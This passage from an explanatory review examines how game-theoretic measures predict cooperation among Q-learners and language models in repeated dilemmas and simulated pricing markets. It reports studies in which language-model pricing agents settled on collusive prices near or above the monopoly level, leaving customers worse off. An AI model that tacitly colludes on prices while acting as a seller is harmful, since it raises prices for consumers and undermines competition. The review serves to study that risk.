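The strategy the programs learned is a better explanation. In both market sizes, the best-scoring program used a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if every seller had charged 4 in the last round or every seller had charged 1, and otherwise it charged 1. If a seller undercuts this program by charging 3, the program charges 1 in the next round. If every seller charges 1 in that round, including the one that undercut, the program then returns to 4.

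| Sellers | Undercutting, two rounds | Cooperating, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5 | 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234 |
| Three | 180 + 0.95 × 20 = 199 | 80 + 0.95 × 80 = 156 |

One round of punishment is enough to deter undercutting in a duopoly, but not in a market with three sellers. Werner found that programs often learned to punish for one round in duopolies but only occasionally in three-seller markets. Grim trigger could support the monopoly price in both markets. As in the prisoner's dilemma, p* is misleading because it is based on a harsher punishment than the programs tend to learn.

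Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary for win-stay, lose-shift also uses one round of punishment, but it doesn't fit this duopoly perfectly. With undercutting at 3 as the temptation, cooperation requires δ to exceed a threshold of exactly 1, so the boundary narrowly predicts defection, yet the programs charged almost the monopoly price. The formula was derived for two actions and constant exploration, neither of which applies to this market.

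In the mixed markets, people played against the trained program, whose strategy was fixed. By the last repeated game, an estimated 61% of those facing one program always cooperated. Another 29% undercut it each time it returned to the monopoly price of 4, although this earned less than cooperating. Prices were lowest in markets with two people and one program, because the program returned to 4 only after both people charged 4 or both charged 1.

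### Keeping the same competitor

Kasberger and colleagues found that Q-learners cooperated much less in the dilemma when they changed partners. Arslan and colleagues tested this in the Calvano market with a randomised experiment whose main hypotheses they registered in advance. Four agents either kept the same competitor throughout or drew a new one at random after each repeated game. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the prices that the researchers measured.

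Keeping the same competitor raised the profit score by 0.27, averaged over 8,000 rounds of training (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs and in all 25 further sets of runs with plain Q-learners. Payoffs and δ were the same whether or not agents changed competitors, so p* cannot explain the difference.

In half of the runs, agents could not see their competitor's price, so they could not detect or punish a price cut. Keeping the same competitor still raised profits in these runs, by 0.52 at the end of training. When prices were visible, the difference was 0.15, which was not distinguishable from zero.

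With hidden prices, most outcomes for permanent pairs were not equilibria. From 80% of starting points, a seller could have profited immediately from a price cut without provoking any response. So these prices don't depend on the threat of punishment that the existence threshold and p* both assume.

Arslan and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from spontaneous coupling, in which two learners' estimates rise and fall together. In support of this, the effect disappeared with only two agents, since each then had only one possible competitor. It was also absent among synchronous learners, which update their estimates for every price at once. But the evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that an agent with several competitors may learn a reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive. When prices were hidden, about half of the similarity between partners' tables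 also appeared between agents that had never interacted.

The number of competitors seems to matter more than how long each pairing lasts. Plain Q-learners with one permanent competitor scored 0.23 higher than those whose competitors kept changing. With about three permanent competitors, the difference was 0.05, and its confidence interval included zero.

### Language models in the repeated dilemma

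A language model may have strong tendencies before the first round, because its training text includes a great deal about cooperation, cartels and the prisoner's dilemma. This differs from a learning agent that starts with a table of zeros or random numbers.

Kasberger and colleagues tested this in a 2023 version of their paper by having two copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, play each of the twelve dilemma games in 250 ten-round conversations. They told each copy the payoffs and the probability of another round, and asked it to maximise its total payoff.

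GPT-3.5 cooperated between 75% and 82% of the time in every game, while people's cooperation ranged from 8% to 89%. At R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where there is no cooperative equilibrium, GPT-3.5 cooperated 76% of the time. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, where p* is 0.03, it cooperated 81% of the time. None of the three measures could have predicted much, because GPT-3.5's cooperation rate hardly varied.

More recent models do respond to the game, but not all in the same way. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues) studied a wide range of two-player games, but all had a fixed length, so they can't show the effect of δ. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) varied both the payoffs and the chance that the game would end. It also avoided the usual wording of the dilemma to make models less likely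 to recognise it.

Each model was asked 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, rather than playing full games. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The initial prompt mentioned only "several rounds". Later prompts gave a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% probability that the game would end after each round.

| Model | Strategy with "several rounds" | Response to a higher chance of ending |
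|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Defects only after being exploited | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Close to win-stay, lose-shift | Less cooperation in the first round and after mutual cooperation |
| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | No consistent direction |
| GPT-5 | Between the strategies of Claude and Gemini | Less cooperation after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection |
| Llama 3.3 70B | A forgiving version of tit-for-tat | None; grim trigger at all four probabilities |

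Llama's strategy changed when the prompt gave a probability of ending, but it did not depend on the value of that probability, so it responded to the prompt's wording rather than to δ.

Pal and colleagues did not compare these responses with p*, and a search found no other 2025 or 2026 studies that test p* on language models. The probabilities they chose also make it hard to separate the measures afterwards. The four probabilities correspond to δ = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which give p* = 0.005, 0.06, 0.14 and 1, respectively. The existence threshold is 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.6, so none of the tested values of δ lies between them. A test would need to use several values in that range, or vary S while holding the other payoffs fixed.

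The five models did not all follow the same rule. Claude and Llama used the same strategy at p* = 0.005 and at p* = 1. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as p* rose, but we would also expect this if they simply cooperate less in shorter games.

The researchers set the payoffs to T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0 and varied x from 0 to 10, where x is what a player gains in a single round by defecting. GPT-5 came close to always defecting when x was high. In a game with a 1% chance of ending, p* is only 0.09 at x = 9, so cooperation is still risk-dominant by a wide margin. Claude kept the same strategy for every x below 10.

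Adding a sentence to the prompt that told models to maximise their own points had a larger effect than most of these changes. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. The derivation of p* already assumes that players maximise their own points, and the original prompt had already described total points as the model's reward. The added sentence changed neither the payoffs nor the length of the game, so its effect must come from how the models interpret the task.

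Models also played each other for exactly ten rounds. There is no cooperative equilibrium in a game of known length, but four of the five models cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the last. The version of p* that Embrey and colleagues developed for such games is 0.06 here, which fits the high initial cooperation but doesn't explain why four models cooperated even in the last round.

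### Language models setting prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put language models in the Calvano market. Most of their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The agents knew their costs, past prices, and their own sales and profits, but not how demand depended on price. The prompt also gave each agent a discount factor.

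Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of $1.80, nearly three-quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two agents with δ = 0 settled at the competitive price of $1.47, and one agent of each kind settled at $1.62. These models responded to δ when it varied between 0 and 0.95, whereas GPT-3.5 had not responded to it over a narrower range. But the existence of a cooperative equilibrium, risk dominance and p* all predict more cooperation at δ = 0.95 than at δ = 0, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better predictor.

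The patient pairs took an average of 195 rounds to settle. Keppo and colleagues counted a pair as settled once its two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds, so the prices were already close after about 95 rounds. The test measures only whether the sellers' prices stay close to each other, and the two impatient agents also passed it.

Varying the number of sellers allows a better comparison of the measures. For each market size, the table adds the competitive and monopoly prices, calculated from the demand formula. It also gives p* for sellers who choose between those two prices and treat their competitors as independent.

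| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Share of the gap | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 73% | 0.05 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 100% | 0.19 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 42% | 0.33 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 26% | 0.44 |

Collusion is an equilibrium and is risk-dominant in all four markets, so neither property explains why it weakened. The decline in collusion from three sellers to five fits the rise in p*, but the increase from two to three does not. Each row comes from only ten runs, and groups of five never settled within the limit of 1,000 rounds. The agents did not know the demand formula, so they could not have calculated p*. If p* affected their behavior, it did so through the profits they experienced or through general expectations about larger markets.

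Higher prices don't always mean more successful collusion. In a smaller set of runs, two patient agents using GPT-5-mini settled at $2.31, well above the monopoly price. Customers were worse off, and the agents lost so many of them that their profit score was only about 0.14, compared with 0.90 for the DeepSeek pair at $1.80.

The effect of keeping the same competitor also depended on the model. In an exploratory experiment, Arslan and colleagues gave language models their own recent history and either kept pairs together or changed them every round. When the prompt omitted the competitor's price, keeping the same competitor raised the profit score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.38, and by 0.44 in a repeat. Mistral-7B stayed near the monopoly level whether or not its competitor changed.

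### Pairing a language model with a Q-learner

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language-model agent with a Q-learner that had already trained against another Q-learner. The Q-learner's table stayed fixed in some runs and continued to update in others. None of these pairs settled within 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two prices in the last round averaged $1.51 with the fixed table and $1.58 with continued learning.

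They attribute this to a failure of communication, in which the language model kept its price steady to signal cooperation and the Q-learner could not interpret the signal. The model's written explanations mention stability and cooperation, but the researchers caution that such text doesn't reveal how a model reached its decision.

Another possible reason is that the agents had not trained together. When Arslan and colleagues paired trained agents with unfamiliar partners of the same type, their profit score still fell by 0.18. Without a comparison between two Q-learners that had not trained together, we can't tell how much of the failure comes from mixing types of algorithm.

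Exploration may also have made it hard for the learning version to pass the test. Its exploration rate was exp(−0.004t) after t rounds. If t was reset to zero when the Q-learner was paired with the language model, the Q-learner would still have made about two random choices in the final 100 rounds, and one badly timed choice is enough to restart the count. The fixed version didn't have this problem and also failed, so exploration can't be the only cause.

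The mixed pair's final price of $1.58 is about the same as the average for two language models when only one could see its competitor's past prices. Keppo and colleagues classify the mixed pair as low collusion and the two language models as medium. Mixing algorithms clearly prevented stable prices, but it did not always bring prices down to the competitive level.

### Settling in a conversation and settling in training

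Settling after 195 rounds, as a pair of language models does, is different from converging after millions, as a pair of Q-learners does. Training updates a Q-learner's table until the table contains a settled move for every situation it can represent, including a defection by the other player.

The language models' parameters did not change during the pricing games. In each round, the agent received a prompt containing up to 100 recent rounds and its own previous plan, then set a new price. Rounds older than that could affect the next price only through their influence on more recent prices or the plan. If the game restarted with no history or plan, the agent would retain nothing from earlier play.

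A steady price therefore doesn't show that a language model has settled on a strategy. The model might respond to a price cut in a way that the first 195 rounds don't reveal, or respond differently once an earlier price war is no longer in its history. Pal and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking directly about every possible outcome, although the models' answers cover only the last one or two rounds.

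Learning basins also need a different definition for language models, because a language model has no table of starting estimates. It starts from the prompt, the history, and everything it learned before the game. Two agents with the same payoffs and the same δ can start far apart because one prompt contains an extra sentence. Two copies of the same model may agree quickly more because training gave them similar expectations than because of anything they learned about each other.

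### Why field data cannot yet test p*

Some evidence from real markets suggests that pricing software raises prices. Werner reports that Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins in German petrol-station duopolies rose by 28% when both stations adopted pricing software, but did not rise when only one did. This is consistent with software that learns to collude, but the researchers could not see which algorithms the stations used. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data on pricing by language models because firms have only recently started using them to set prices.

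Researchers could not calculate p* from price records alone, even complete ones. If two stations always charge the same high price, the records contain no examples of what a station would earn if it undercut the other (T) or was undercut (S). Researchers would have to estimate both from a model of demand. They would also need the firms' costs and δ, which depends on how quickly competitors can respond as well as on how much firms value future profits.

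To test whether p* predicts behaviour because sellers doubt their competitors, researchers would also need to measure that doubt. Price data don't show whether a manager believes a rival will keep its price high. A Q-learner has no such belief, and the closest equivalents are its training partners and starting estimates, which firms usually keep secret. High prices could come from a low p*, optimistic beliefs, a long history with one competitor, or software that is better at predicting demand.
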